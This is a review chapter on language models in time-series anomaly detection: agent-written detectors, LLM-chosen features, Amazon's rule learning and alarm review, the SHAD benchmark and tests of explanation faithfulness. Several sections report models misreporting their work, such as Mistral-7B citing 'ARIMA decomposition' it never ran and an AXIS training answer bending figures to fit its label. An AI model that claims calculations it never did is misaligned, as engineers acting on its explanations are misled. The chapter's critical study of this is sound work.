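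## Having the model write, feed or check a classical detector

FAME and the program that Gemini wrote for tables use a language model only during set-up. Researchers have split the work in similar ways for time series and other logs. The model writes a detector, supplies its inputs or checks its alarms, while an ordinary program calculates the anomaly scores. That program works on the original numbers, so tokenization no longer matters, and it gives the same answer every time.

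Early systems used language models to write detection rules. In *Argos* (2025), a language model receives samples of measurements from a cloud service and writes a Python function that labels each reading normal or anomalous. *CodeAD* (2025) does the same for logs with several agents (language models that work through a task in steps). One agent writes rules for normal log windows and another writes rules for anomalous ones. The system then tests each rule, a repair agent fixes any syntax errors, and another agent makes the rule more general.

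### Letting an agent search for a detector

In October 2026, Berghaus had an agent search for a complete detector. It started from a simple z-score program and repeated the same cycle about 100 times in an hour:

1. Read the current program and the scores of earlier attempts.
2. Change the program, by anything from a new constant to a complete rewrite.
3. Run it through a fixed test that the agent could not edit.
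4. Read the new score.

The agent could review both its failures and its successes, and the search returned the highest-scoring program. Berghaus asked for a short program built on a single principle, to discourage the agent from combining many methods.

The scores measured how well the agent's program found artificial anomalies that a generator had planted in the last 30% of each series' training data. Some were spikes or shifts in level, but in the univariate tests most stayed within the normal range of values. For these, the generator froze the signal, shuffled the readings in a stretch, changed the speed of a cycle, or copied a genuine stretch into the wrong place. A program that looked only for extreme values would therefore have scored badly. Because the scoring didn't depend on real anomaly labels, an engineer could use the same method on a machine with no recorded faults.

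### What Claude Opus 4.8 wrote

The most successful search used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Berghaus ran it once for univariate series and once for multivariate ones, and both times it produced a detector that compares the rhythms in each window with those in normal windows. The univariate program works as follows:

1. Cut the series into overlapping windows of several lengths, from 24 to 300 readings if the series is long.
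2. Use the Fourier transform to find p_k, the share of each window's power at frequency k.
3. Describe the window with 19 numbers. Eleven of them measure the share of power in different frequency bands. The other eight include the spectral entropy, the centre of the spectrum (Σ k × p_k, which rises when a rhythm speeds up) and a measure of whether part of the window has gone quiet:

   γ = log(smallest standard deviation in any quarter of the window / standard deviation of the whole window)

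4. Calculate the Mahalanobis distance between these 19 numbers and those of the training windows.
5. Convert the distance into a score, and average the scores over all window lengths:

   score = F⁶ × (1 + 8 / (1 + e^(3 − d)))

In the last formula, F is the share of training windows with a smaller distance than the window being scored, and d is how far that window's distance lies above the training median, in units based on the MAD. A window at the median has F = 0.5 and d = 0, so it scores about 0.02. A window whose distance is far above any in the training data scores nearly 9.

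A sensor that freezes at a perfectly normal value is hard to detect from the value alone, but it makes γ strongly negative.

The multivariate program uses windows of up to 80 readings and measures the power of every channel in six frequency bands. It combines these measurements into one Mahalanobis distance, so it can detect a broken relationship between channels. The program needs a long recording to learn from. Stanzione and colleagues' storage cluster, with 171 channels, would produce 1,026 measurements per window, but an 18-hour recording would supply only 24 training windows, far too few to estimate how the measurements vary together.

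Both published programs can also miss a lasting shift in level, because they subtract each window's mean and everything they measure afterwards depends only on variation around it. If every reading in a window is 50 units too high, the window gets the same score as a normal one, so the shift shows up only in windows that contain its beginning or end. Little in the search favored programs that avoid this problem, because the artificial anomalies in the univariate tests lasted at most 220 readings, less than the 300 in the longest windows. Berghaus warns more generally that the detectors may miss types of anomaly that the generator represents poorly.

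### How the program compares

On the 11 univariate data sets Berghaus took from TSB-AD, the program's mean VUS-PR was 0.539. The best of the closest existing methods was an older detector based on the Fourier transform, which scored 0.350. When Berghaus kept the Mahalanobis distance but replaced the 19 numbers with the standard Catch22 features, the score fell to 0.284.

Berghaus repeated the search with two other language models, and also tried one of them with a different search method, evolutionary search, which keeps a population of programs and often merges ideas from several of them. The table shows mean VUS-PR, calculated from the scores for each data set.

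| Detector | 11 univariate data sets | 5 multivariate data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Program by Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.539 | 0.352 |
| Time-RCD, pretrained on artificial series | 0.506 | 0.260 |
| Program by MiniMax-2.5, evolutionary search | 0.408 | 0.292 |
| Program by MiniMax-2.5 | 0.396 | 0.268 |
| Principal component analysis of windows, a classical method | 0.326 | 0.314 |
| Program by GPT 5.6 Terra | 0.292 | 0.371 |

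On univariate data, the program Opus wrote has a small and uneven lead over Time-RCD. It scored higher on six of the 11 data sets, and Time-RCD would be ahead on average without the two where the program gained most. It is still remarkable that a page or two of code matched a large pretrained network.

Berghaus concludes that the choice of language model matters more than the search method. The results vary widely between models, but each search ran only once for each type of series, so some of the variation could be luck. GPT 5.6 Terra produced the worst univariate program of the four and the best multivariate one, which is hard to explain by the model's ability alone. Repeating each search ten times would show how much of the variation is chance. The search method did affect the style of the programs, with evolutionary search producing long mixtures of standard methods despite instructions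 to use a single principle.

On TAB's univariate series, k-means had the highest VUS-PR at 0.362, followed by the program Opus wrote at 0.319 and Time-RCD at 0.315. On the multivariate series, all four generated programs scored between 0.390 and 0.499, while k-means, the best of the existing detectors, scored 0.325.

The programs Opus wrote are also fast. On one CPU core, the univariate program took an average of 0.059 seconds per series and the multivariate one 0.054. Time-RCD took 0.011 seconds on univariate series and 1.9 on multivariate ones, but it ran on a GPU. K-means took 0.9 and 4.0 seconds on a CPU core. The search fits within a $20 subscription, and after that there is no language model to pay for.

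### Having the model supply the features

*LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Attia El Hili, Tiomoko and Ancourt, September 2026) limits the language model to choosing the features that a fixed detector calculates for each window. The detector scores each feature by its distance from the median divided by the MAD, then averages the scores. It can't detect an anomaly that doesn't affect any of the chosen features.

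The features come from a language model, which is given ten plots of windows from one domain, such as medical data or web traffic. Five plots contain a labelled anomaly and five don't. The prompt doesn't name the domain, which makes it harder for the model to recall features already used on the benchmark. The model writes ten short Python functions, and a selection program picks the most useful ones using labelled tuning series. The table shows VUS-PR averaged over TSB-AD's 350 univariate evaluation series.

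| Candidate features | VUS-PR |
|---|---|
| Catch22 | 0.362 |
| Ten features chosen by hand | 0.529 |
| Ten features written by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.569 |
| Hand-chosen and generated features together | 0.588 |

The best entry on the public leaderboard, a fine-tuned version of Time-RCD, scored 0.59. These figures aren't comparable with Berghaus's 0.539, because Attia El Hili and colleagues use real labels and weight every series equally, while Berghaus uses no labels in the search and weights every data set equally. Catch22 did badly in both studies. It was designed for series on a common scale and largely ignores their level. It is therefore a fairly weak baseline for Berghaus's agent, and ten sensible features chosen by hand would have tested the agent's choices better.

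Most of Gemini's advantage over the hand-chosen features comes from recordings of human activity, where its features scored 0.513 and the hand-chosen ones 0.238. This domain accounts for 0.034 of the overall gain of 0.040. The anomalies there are shifts in level. Gemini identified them in the plots and proposed the mean, the median and similar features, while the hand-chosen set contained no measure of level. A person could add one in a single line of code, but would first have to look at the data and notice the omission. The language model does this for between half a cent and seven cents per domain.

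The generated features did not always beat the hand-chosen set, as those written by Claude Sonnet 5 scored lower, at 0.497. Combining generated and hand-chosen features improved on the generated features alone in all 12 comparisons (three models, each with four random samples of plots). This improvement depended on a selection rule that avoids near-duplicate features. With a simpler rule that ranks features one by one, the combined set did slightly worse than the generated features alone for both Gemini models.

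### Turning expert judgement into rules

A deviation can be welcome, such as a sudden drop in the share of time that a product is out of stock. *LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning* (Zhang and Jain, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to apply this sort of business knowledge to hundreds of millions of products each week.

The system learns its rules in three stages. First, several vision-language models look at plots of weekly stock data and a description of the business, and decide whether the latest week is anomalous. The system keeps a label only if all the models agree, and human experts review samples and correct the prompts. Next, a language model writes rules that reproduce these labels. A program counts the errors and reports whether the rules raise too many alarms or too few, and the language model adjusts them. This repeats until the rules are accurate enough or stop improving.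 Finally, the language model sorts the rules into categories that an employee can understand. A "Critical Stock-Out Crisis", for example, includes any week when the measured value is at least 80, or at least 50 and more than ten times the previous week's.

Zhang and Jain tested the rules on 10,000 products, of which 892 were anomalous.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
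| Claude Sonnet 4, asked directly | 97.0 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 18,234 seconds |
| Learned rules | 93.0 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 4.27 seconds |
| Amazon's version of isolation forest | 80.0 | 84.0 | 81.9 | 1,250 seconds |

The rules missed about 80 anomalies and raised about 60 false alarms, but they ran more than 4,000 times as fast as Claude. At these speeds, checking a hundred million products would take about 12 hours with the rules and almost six years with Claude, although Amazon could divide either job among many machines.

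The accuracy figures are biased towards the language models because the test labels came from the same process as the training labels. Claude's 96.0 therefore largely measures its agreement with earlier judgements by itself and similar models. Requiring all the models to agree probably also removed many of the difficult cases. The test shows that a few readable rules can reproduce most of the models' judgements, but it is weaker evidence of how often those judgements are right.

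Zhang and Jain also trained conventional classifiers on the labels, using a random forest and a similar method called XGBoost. Both did worse in a holiday week when demand rose for many products at once, while the rules remained accurate. The comparison covered only five consecutive weeks.

### Reviewing the alarms of a cheap detector

A language model can also check another detector's alarms. A fast program scans all the data for suspicious stretches, and the language model decides which of them deserve attention. Since most data is normal, this saves a lot of computation. He et al. use a small image model to find suspicious intervals in plots and a larger vision-language model to check them against a plot of the whole series. This takes 20 to 30 times fewer tokens than asking the larger model about every window.

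In *LEAD* (Chandrayan, Zidi and colleagues, 2025), Amazon tried the approach on 1,241 motors at two of its warehouse sites. Each day, a program compares each motor's last 24 hourly readings of electric current with those from the previous week, using the Wasserstein distance. This measures how far the readings in one set would have to move, on average, to match the other set. The program sends the quarter of motors with the largest distances to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in batches of 15. Claude's instructions are to look for a lasting change of at least 0.1 amps and to ignore brief spikes.

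Chandrayan and colleagues had no labelled anomalies, so they checked the alarms against maintenance records. An alarm counted as correct if a technician worked on the motor within seven days of it. Recall was the share of maintenance jobs that had an alarm within that window.

| Method | Precision, site 1 | Recall, site 1 | Precision, site 2 | Recall, site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical filter alone | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
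| Claude alone | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Filter, then Claude | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

At the first site, 86% of the filter's alarms were false. After Claude reviewed them, 28% of the remaining alarms were false. Amazon's existing detector, which engineers had tuned for precision, was nearly as precise, with 33% false alarms, but it caught only 2% of the maintenance jobs. In a slightly stricter setting that sent Claude 15% of the motors, the combined system used a twelfth of the tokens Claude needed to examine every motor separately, and the daily run took under a minute and a half instead of 21 minutes.

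Whether the combination is better depends on how serious a missed fault is. Chandrayan and colleagues wanted to avoid unnecessary maintenance, so they used F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision. The combined system scores higher on F0.5 at both sites, but Claude alone scores higher on ordinary F1, by 0.30 to 0.23 at one site and 0.48 to 0.38 at the other.

The precision of 0.72 also overstates how well the system predicts trouble, because it includes alarms raised after the maintenance, when the work itself may have changed the current. If only earlier alarms count, precision at the first site falls to 0.29 and recall to 0.06. Some faults can't be predicted from this data because they leave no trace in the current. One breakdown, for example, came from a faulty light sensor.

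### Why a filter cannot find what the detector missed

A reviewer that sees only the detector's alarms can reject them but can't add new ones. Its recall is therefore

final recall = (share of anomalies that the detector flags) × (share of those that the reviewer keeps)

At Amazon's second site, the filter caught 76% of the maintenance jobs and Claude kept about a third of those, so together they found about 25%. If Claude had kept every job the filter caught, the total would have been only 76%.

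The choice of first-stage detector therefore determines which kinds of anomaly the system can find. Suppose a motor normally draws 1 amp. Drawing 3 amps for one hour of the day gives a Wasserstein distance of 2/24, or about 0.08, while drawing 1.1 amps all day gives 0.1, so the filter ranks the small lasting change as more suspicious than the large spike. That suits warehouse motors, which often draw a burst of current when they start. On NASA's spacecraft data, however, the same filter missed a single-point anomaly, which therefore never reached the language model.

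Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Time Series Anomaly Detectors using Large Language Models*, tested language models as reviewers of a detector's alarms on 18 series from the UCR archive. They used the labels to set a nearest-neighbour detector's threshold low enough to catch the anomaly in every series. The detector raised 168 alarms, 39 of them correct. They then gave a language model a plot of each suspicious stretch laid over a similar normal stretch and asked whether the two had the same shape. In some tests they also gave it a description of the data, such as a note that the recording contains two kinds of heartbeat. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

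| Reviewer | False alarms left | Correct alarms left | Anomalies still found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 129 | 39 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, plots only | 122 | 39 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, plots and description | about 95 | 33 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, plots and description | 67 | 33 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, plots only | 54 | 26 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, numbers and description | 122 | 38 | 17 |

Every reviewer that removed a large share of the false alarms also rejected at least one real anomaly. The 11B model with descriptions removed almost half the false alarms, but precision rose only from 23% to 33%. Descriptions made the 11B model reject more alarms and the 90B model reject fewer, which suggests that neither used them reliably. These were 2024 models, and current ones might do much better.

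The test is also effectively smaller than 18 series. Nine had no false alarms to remove, and four produced 115 of the 129 false alarms, so a reviewer that happened to judge those four correctly would do well overall.

### Specialised analysers with a judge

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert*, divide the work among several copies of a language model and give them classical methods as tools. Their system, SAGE, examines 400 readings at a time. Four analysers look for different kinds of anomaly:

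- The point analyser looks for isolated outliers, using z-scores and moving statistics.
- The structural analyser looks for lasting changes in level, trend or variability, using tests that locate change points.
- The seasonal analyser looks for changes in rhythm, using the Fourier transform and related methods.
- The pattern analyser looks for distorted shapes, using methods that compare parts of the series with one another.

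The tools work on the original numbers, while the language models get a short summary and plots. Another copy of the model, the detector, weighs the evidence, gives each suspected anomaly a score from 0 to 100 and drops those below 50. It may also add an anomaly that all four analysers missed, if it is visible in the data or the plot. The detector also receives examples from a program that adds artificial anomalies to normal stretches of the same series. A last copy, the supervisor, writes a report.

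With Claude Sonnet 4.6, SAGE had an average pointwise F1 of 66.3 on Yahoo's data and two collections of web-service measurements. To save money, Kang and colleagues tested only 5% of each series in those two collections. The best of the trained neural networks in the main comparison scored 46.1. A simple classical method, which removes the trend and regular cycle and scores what is left, reached 53.2 in a supplementary test.

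The numerical tools help much more on some data than on others. Without them, F1 fell from 79.7 to 34.8 on Yahoo's series, but only from 58.1 to 56.1 on one of the other collections. Kang and colleagues did not give the same tool outputs to an ordinary program that combines scores, so the experiment can't show how much the language model's judgement adds to the tools.

The choice of model matters just as much:

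| Model used in SAGE | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.6 |

SAGE scored below the simple classical method with every model except Sonnet 4.6, so its arrangement of analysers does not by itself make a weak model a good detector.

Finding an anomaly was also easier than identifying its type. On artificial series, the pattern analyser located 97% of the distorted or shifted shapes, but SAGE's most confident label matched the true type in only 31% of the cases it found.

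SAGE took about 80 seconds per window with Sonnet 4.6 and, in one typical run, used about 27,000 tokens. Berghaus's univariate program would need about 2 milliseconds for the same 400 readings. SAGE's windows don't overlap, so an alarm may also be delayed until the current window is full, which takes up to 6 hours and 40 minutes for a sensor that reports once a minute. Kang and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first so that SAGE examines only suspicious windows. They have not tested this, and they note that the first detector could miss anomalies.

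## Whether the explanations can be believed

SAGE found nearly all the distorted shapes in its test but usually gave them the wrong label. An engineer who trusts a wrong label may repair the wrong part, so explanations have to be tested separately from alarms.

### Four ways to be wrong

Suppose a cold store reports its temperature in °C once an hour:

4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 12, 5, 4, 5

The seventh reading is high because somebody left the door open. A model's explanation could fail in any of these ways:

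- No anomaly exists. Given only the first six readings, the model reports a "sudden drop" at the third, which is normal variation.
- The place or channel is wrong. The model says that the temperature reached 12 at the ninth hour, or it blames the humidity sensor.
- The cause is wrong. The model says that the compressor failed. The readings fit that story as well as they fit an open door, so nobody can refute it from the series alone.
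- The account is true but did not drive the verdict. The model says that 12 is far above the usual range, which is correct, but it would have raised an alarm whatever the readings were.

Explanations that fail in the first two ways are plainly hallucinated, because the data contradict them. A wrong cause is harder to catch, since the data may neither support it nor rule it out. The last failure is a lack of faithfulness, which can't be detected by comparing the explanation with the data.

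### The SHAD benchmark

Stanzione and colleagues published their storage-cluster recordings in October 2026 as a benchmark called SHAD. It has 215 recordings, 83 of them normal and 132 with a failure. Engineers caused the failures by disconnecting disks, cutting servers off from the network or slowing their connections, and killing storage processes while a program sent the cluster a steady stream of requests. The true cause, timing and severity of each failure are therefore known.

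Five language models then filled in a questionnaire about the recordings. It asked whether there was an anomaly, which channel it affected (naming one was enough), when it happened, what type it was and how severe it was. Each model answered in a single call without tools, so it could not enlarge part of a plot or run a calculation. The prompt also asked for reasons, but Stanzione and colleagues scored only the five answers. SHAD therefore tests whether models get the facts that an explanation needs, but does not test the explanation itself.

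The table gives each model's average over the three input formats (features, plots and descriptions).

| Model | Anomaly present, F1 | Type, F1 | Severity, F1 | Time, accuracy | Affected channel, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 12% | 0.6% |
| Gemini | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 5% | 0.6% |
| Mistral | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 3% | 1.8% |
| Llama | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 3% | 0.9% |
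| Grok | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 5% | 4.8% |

The first column overstates how well the models did, because most of them reported an anomaly nearly every time. Stanzione and colleagues probably averaged F1 over the normal and anomalous recordings, weighted by the number of each. Under that method, a program that always answers "yes" would score about 0.47, and four of the five models scored within about two points of that. The fifth, Grok, called most recordings normal, especially when it received the feature list.

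The models identified the type of anomaly best from plots, with an F1 of 21%, compared with 19% from features and 14% from descriptions. They tended to name disks as the cause.

Even with the best format, accuracy at naming an affected channel is 2%, far below chance. When a single server fails, the labels mark all 47 of its channels as affected, so a random pick from the 171 channels would be right 27% of the time. Across all the recordings with a failure, random picks would be right about 30% of the time.

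The labels probably explain much of this. They mark only the channels of the component that the engineers attacked, but 30 of the 171 channels describe the whole cluster, and some of these show the damage most clearly. Losing a server, for example, cuts total traffic by about a third, but a model that pointed to this symptom would have been marked wrong. The low scores may therefore partly reflect cases where models noticed a symptom but failed to trace it to its source. Answers that did not match the exact channel names could also have lowered the scores.

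Some recordings are ambiguous even to someone who knows the system. In 16 of the 46 experiments with killed storage processes, a bug made the server's monitoring software discard its other measurements. The missing data is the most obvious anomaly in those recordings, so an explanation that the monitoring software broke would be true but wouldn't match the label. Other faults may leave hardly any trace. One slowed connection had at most 0.8 milliseconds of extra delay and lost at most 0.2% of its data packets.

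Classical detectors were also poor at identifying the affected channels. Stanzione and colleagues took three of the best detectors on SHAD and ranked the channels by their contribution to the anomaly score. They scored the rankings with NDCG, which is highest when the affected channels come first. No detector beat a random ranking by more than 0.03 on any type of failure, and for single-disk failures, which affect only four channels, all three scored 0.00. A detector can evidently detect failures well without showing where they are. The experiment used only this simple ranking, and more elaborate attribution methods might do better.

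### What happened when the models got help

Stanzione and colleagues also simulated a pipeline in which other programs had already done part of the work without error. Telling the models whether an anomaly was present raised their accuracy by about 7 percentage points in identifying the affected channel and 8 in identifying the timing. Also telling them which components were affected raised timing accuracy to roughly 20%, 14 points above the original result.

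The same information raised F1 on the type of anomaly by only 5 points. This is surprisingly little, because if the only affected component is a disk, the failure is almost certainly a disk failure. A server failure and a killed process are harder to tell apart this way, since both can affect all of a server's channels. Judgements of severity did not improve. Better detectors alone would therefore not make these models' explanations reliable, at least when a model has to answer in one call.

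The results tables list the models only by family, so they don't show whether the Claude or Gemini model, for example, was the strongest version available in October 2026. The set-up probably matters at least as much as the version. A model that had to judge 171 channels from small plots was at a great disadvantage compared with an agent that can query the data, as newer root-cause analysis systems do.

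### Explanations graded by hand

SHAD's questionnaire has fixed answers, but most explanations are free text, so someone has to judge whether they are right. Dong and colleagues did this by hand in 2024. They took 100 stretches of 1,080 readings from each of four data sets and asked the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to list the anomalous positions and give a short explanation. They counted an explanation as good if its reasons were sensible and it identified the right positions. They put explanations with sensible reasons but a wrong position or value in a separate group.

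| Data set | Good | Sensible, but with a wrong position or value |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 25 | 24 |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 26 | 5 |
| Heart recordings (SVDB) | 9 | 3 |
| Web-service measurements (IOPS) | 25 | 35 |

The explanations made sense for 152 stretches and, if every stretch was graded, were bad for the other 248. Of the 152 that made sense, 67 (44%) contained a false position or value. These would be the most misleading to an engineer who reads only the text, because the wording gives no sign of the error.

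GPT-4 did best on spikes and dips, although it sometimes called a dip a spike. On the heart recordings it kept looking for isolated extremes and sometimes flagged the regular spike of a normal heartbeat. It also listed positions beyond the end of the series in 21% to 29% of the stretches.

Dong and colleagues graded the explanations by hand, and the results were better than the detection scores. On Yahoo's data, GPT-4 had an F1 of only 0.02, the lowest of the nine methods compared, yet they graded about half of its explanations there as good or sensible. One reason is that a reply can explain one anomaly well and also list dozens of false positions. Other readers might also have graded the explanations differently.

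They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on artificial series. A program inserted each anomaly and filled in a template with its true type and position, and GPT-4 reworded the result. On 300 test series, 78 of the tuned model's explanations were good and another 15 were sensible but had a false detail. The share with false details was much lower than GPT-4's, but the data were easier and the explanations were vaguer. Many described little more than a sudden change in the values. Such a description contains almost nothing that could be wrong, so a model can get a low error count by being uninformative.

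### Explanations graded by another model

Grading explanations by hand is slow, so Cherkaoui (2025) used a language model to grade them in *Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection and Explanation*, a master's thesis that builds on SigLLM. Cherkaoui added artificial anomalies of seven types, each about a dozen readings long, to normal NASA spacecraft data. Mistral-7B explained the anomalies, and the grading model compared each explanation with the labelled type and answered 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

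When Mistral had to find and explain the anomalies in one step, between 10% and 17% of its explanations matched. Splitting the work into two steps did not help. Many of these failures were errors in detection, so Cherkaoui also told the model which values were anomalous and asked only for an explanation, which raised accuracy to 30.2%.

It varied enormously by type:

| Anomaly | Correct type when told which values were anomalous |
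|---|---|
| Outlier | 84% |
| Sudden spike | 48% |
| Mixture of types | 42% |
| Sudden drop | 20% |
| Change in variability | 18% |
| Lasting change in level | 14% |
| Gradual drift | 0% |

The likeliest explanation is that Mistral called almost everything an outlier or a spike, and was right when that happened to be the label.

The test was also difficult for reasons that have little to do with understanding. The model had to name the type of anomaly, but the published prompt doesn't list the seven types, so it had to guess the terms. The prompt also gives the anomalous values without their positions, and the same values may occur in normal parts of the series. The thesis's counts are inconsistent too, with 265 anomalies reported in total but 53 of each type, which would make 371. The 30.2% figure is best read as a rough result for one small model from 2023. Cherkaoui acknowledges that scoring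 an explanation by whether it matches a label may miss useful content.

The most striking explanations in the thesis describe work the model never did. In one, Mistral attributed its finding to "ARIMA decomposition", and in others to exponential smoothing or a z-score test. It had no tools, and the prompts contained no such results. Dong and colleagues found similar behaviour in Llama-3, which once generated a sentence that gave a value's z-score as 1.29 and also put the value more than 2 standard deviations from the mean. In both studies, the statistical terms make the explanations more convincing but not more reliable, because the models didn't do the calculations.

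### Training a model to explain: AXIS

The group that built Time-RCD tried to tie explanations more closely to the data. Lan, Le and colleagues (2025), in *AXIS*, start from an interval that somebody has already picked out and train a system to answer questions about it. They leave the language model itself unchanged and give it three extra inputs:

1. The values in the interval, rescaled and written as whole numbers.
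2. One vector (a list of numbers) for each step of the interval, which carries information about the rest of the series. A separate network, trained much as Time-RCD was, produces these vectors from the whole series.
3. Eight vectors that are the same for every series and contain general information about the task.

The vectors have to be in a form that the language model can use. AXIS therefore learns 1,024 prototypes s_j, each a mixture of the vectors that the model uses for its own vocabulary, and represents step t as a weighted average of them:

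h_t = Σ_j a_tj × s_j

The weights a_tj depend on the separate network's output at that step. The system uses them to represent each step of the series as a blend of the language model's words. During this stage, training changes only the part of the system that produces this blend.

AXIS had the highest average score on each of the three kinds of question tested. The table compares it with GPT-4o, which received a plot with the interval highlighted, and with the best text-based prompt. Scores are out of 5.

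| Question | AXIS | GPT-4o with a plot | Best text prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 4.19 | 4.09 | 3.78 |
| Open-ended | 3.02 | 2.68 | 2.86 |
| True or false | 3.65 | 2.64 | 3.32 |

There is fairly good evidence that the answers depend on the data. When Lan and colleagues removed the numbers in the interval, accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 2.87 to 2.00. When they removed the vectors for the individual steps, the true-or-false score fell from 3.65 to 2.44. The scores would not have fallen so much if the system had merely produced plausible text.

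### When models write the answers and the grades

Language models wrote both the questions and the answers that AXIS was trained on, and another language model, Gemini 2.5, graded the results. The training answers had some factual basis, because a program inserted each anomaly and kept a normal copy of the series. The model that wrote the answer received both versions and a description of the anomaly. But a model given the right conclusion can misdescribe the evidence to fit it.

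In one published example, the answer appears to fit its numbers to the description it was given. The description says that the interval contains five consecutive spikes, and the answer lists "five elevated values" of 2.26, 2.05, 2.05, 2.05 and 0.71. But it then gives the normal level as about 0.7, which makes the fifth value a normal reading. The answer also breaks an instruction not to quote exact values. Lan and colleagues describe a quality check that compares answers with labels, but this answer would pass because it agrees with its label. A model trained on many answers like this could learn to cite numbers that only sound right.

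The grader can miss the same kind of mistake. In one comparison from Lan and colleagues, AXIS describes a brief increase "at steps 6 and 7" but lists three values for the two steps. Gemini, the grader, gave the answer full marks. AXIS may well have been right that the interval was normal, but full marks do not mean that the details of its explanation were correct.

A grader that compares wording as well as content could also favour AXIS for its style alone, because AXIS was trained on answers written in the same way as the test's reference answers and GPT-4o was not. On multiple-choice questions, where style should matter least, AXIS led GPT-4o by only 0.10. Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions have definite answers, so a program could grade them exactly, and publishing that accuracy would resolve part of the doubt.

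Lan and colleagues also asked people to rank the explanations, and AXIS had the best average rank for all three kinds of question, so its lead is probably not just an artefact of the automatic grader. But people ranking several fluent paragraphs may not check the figures in them either.

AXIS also has a limit that better training data would not remove, because it explains an interval that something else selected. If an autoencoder raised the alarm, AXIS can describe, perhaps correctly, what is odd about the readings. But it has no access to the autoencoder's computation, so an engineer would be wrong to treat the description as an explanation of why the alarm was raised.

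### The dispute over faithfulness

When the same model gives the verdict and the explanation, the explanation may reflect how the model reached the verdict, but researchers disagree about how to test this. A 2026 study found that language models' explanations of their own answers help to predict their behaviour. A position paper from the same year argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit such explanations. The dispute concerns language models in general, including the written reasoning of models that other systems monitor, but it applies directly to anomaly detection.

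The case for self-explanations is that they can help an observer predict how the model would respond to a slightly different series. If they do, they must carry some information about the model's behaviour. In the cold store, the explanation "12 is far above the usual range" implies that the model would still raise an alarm at 11 but not at 4. If the model behaves this way, the explanation was useful, even if nobody knows what happened inside the network.

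An explanation can help predict a model's behaviour without describing how the model reached its verdict. A sensible outsider would also say "12 is far above the usual range", and an outsider's explanation might predict the model's behaviour just as well as the model's own. A fair comparison would therefore include a different model's explanations of the same verdict. Even if explanations improve prediction on average, some may be badly misleading, and an engineer has to act on individual ones.

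A test can also reject a truthful explanation. A common test changes one part of the input and checks whether the verdict changes as the explanation implies. Suppose the door had stayed open for three hours and the temperature had read 12, 13 and 12. A model might truthfully cite the 13, yet replacing it with a 4 would not stop the alarm, because two high readings remain. The explanation would fail the test only because it was incomplete. Short explanations always leave something out, so a test has to distinguish omissions from false reasons.

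This doesn't help the case for the models in SHAD that reported an anomaly nearly every time, because their verdicts hardly depended on the recording, whatever reasons they gave. We can see that without a theory of faithfulness. For anomaly detection, it is usually more useful to ask whether a particular explanation passes a particular check.

### Checks that work on numbers

Explanations of numerical data are easier to verify than explanations of prose, because a program can check much of what they claim. The simplest check is to recompute every figure. The model would list each claim in a fixed form, with the channel, the start and end of the anomaly, the value and any statistic. A program would then confirm that the positions exist, that the values appear there, that the data increases where the model reports a "rise", and that the statistics are correct.

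Suppose a model flags the 12 in the cold store with the explanation that it is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean. The mean is 5.3 and the standard deviation 2.28, so the z-score is 2.9 and the explanation is false. But the median-based score is 9.4, well above the usual cut-off of 3.5, so the alarm is justified. The program should therefore reject the explanation but not automatically reject the alarm. Dong and colleagues' results support this. When they discarded every stretch in which GPT-4 had listed impossible positions, F1 fell on three of the four data sets, including a drop from 0.29 to 0.15 on the ECG data.

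Recomputing would also have caught the false fifth spike in AXIS's training data, but it cannot catch what an explanation leaves out. ChatAD's account of the traffic series mentioned a 97 and a 74 that were in the data but left out the 185. A program could find such omissions by running a classical detector and checking that the explanation mentions the highest-scoring readings.

Another check is to remove the alleged anomaly and ask again. The replacement needs some care. In the cold store, the 12 should become a 4, because a 5 would break the alternation and give the model something new to flag. In a longer series, the same hour of a normal day would be a good source. Since models sometimes change their answers for no reason, the program should ask several times and compare how often they raise an alarm:

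effect = (alarm rate for the original series) − (alarm rate after the removal)

If the model raises an alarm 19 times out of 20 before the removal and 2 times out of 20 after it, the effect is 0.85, and the verdict clearly depended on that reading. If it still raises 18 alarms after the removal, the effect is 0.05, and the explanation is probably irrelevant to the verdict, unless the series contains another anomaly. Replacing an equally long normal stretch serves as a control, because it should change little.

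A large effect shows that the reading mattered, but not that it mattered for the stated reason. To test the reason, the program has to change only the property that the explanation names. For example, it can move the 12 to the afternoon without changing its value. This should stop the alarm if the explanation was that the store should never warm up at night, but not if the explanation was that 12 is too high.

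Neither check can establish the physical cause. An open door and a failed compressor may produce the same ten readings, so recomputing the figures will support both explanations equally. Distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the series, such as a door sensor, a maintenance record or a technician's visit. The causes recorded in SHAD are reliable only because engineers broke the machines themselves. Without outside evidence, the model should present a cause as a suggestion about what to inspect first.

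## Watching machines in operation

Most of the tests so far used data in which anomalies were fairly common. Anomalies are rare on a working machine, which changes how to interpret an error rate. Stanzione and colleagues' storage cluster has 171 channels that report every minute, or 246,240 readings a day.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 10 of those readings are anomalous and a detector catches 9 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the normal readings, which sounds excellent but comes to about 246 false alarms a day. The share of alarms that are real is then

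precision = 9 / (9 + 246) = 3.5%

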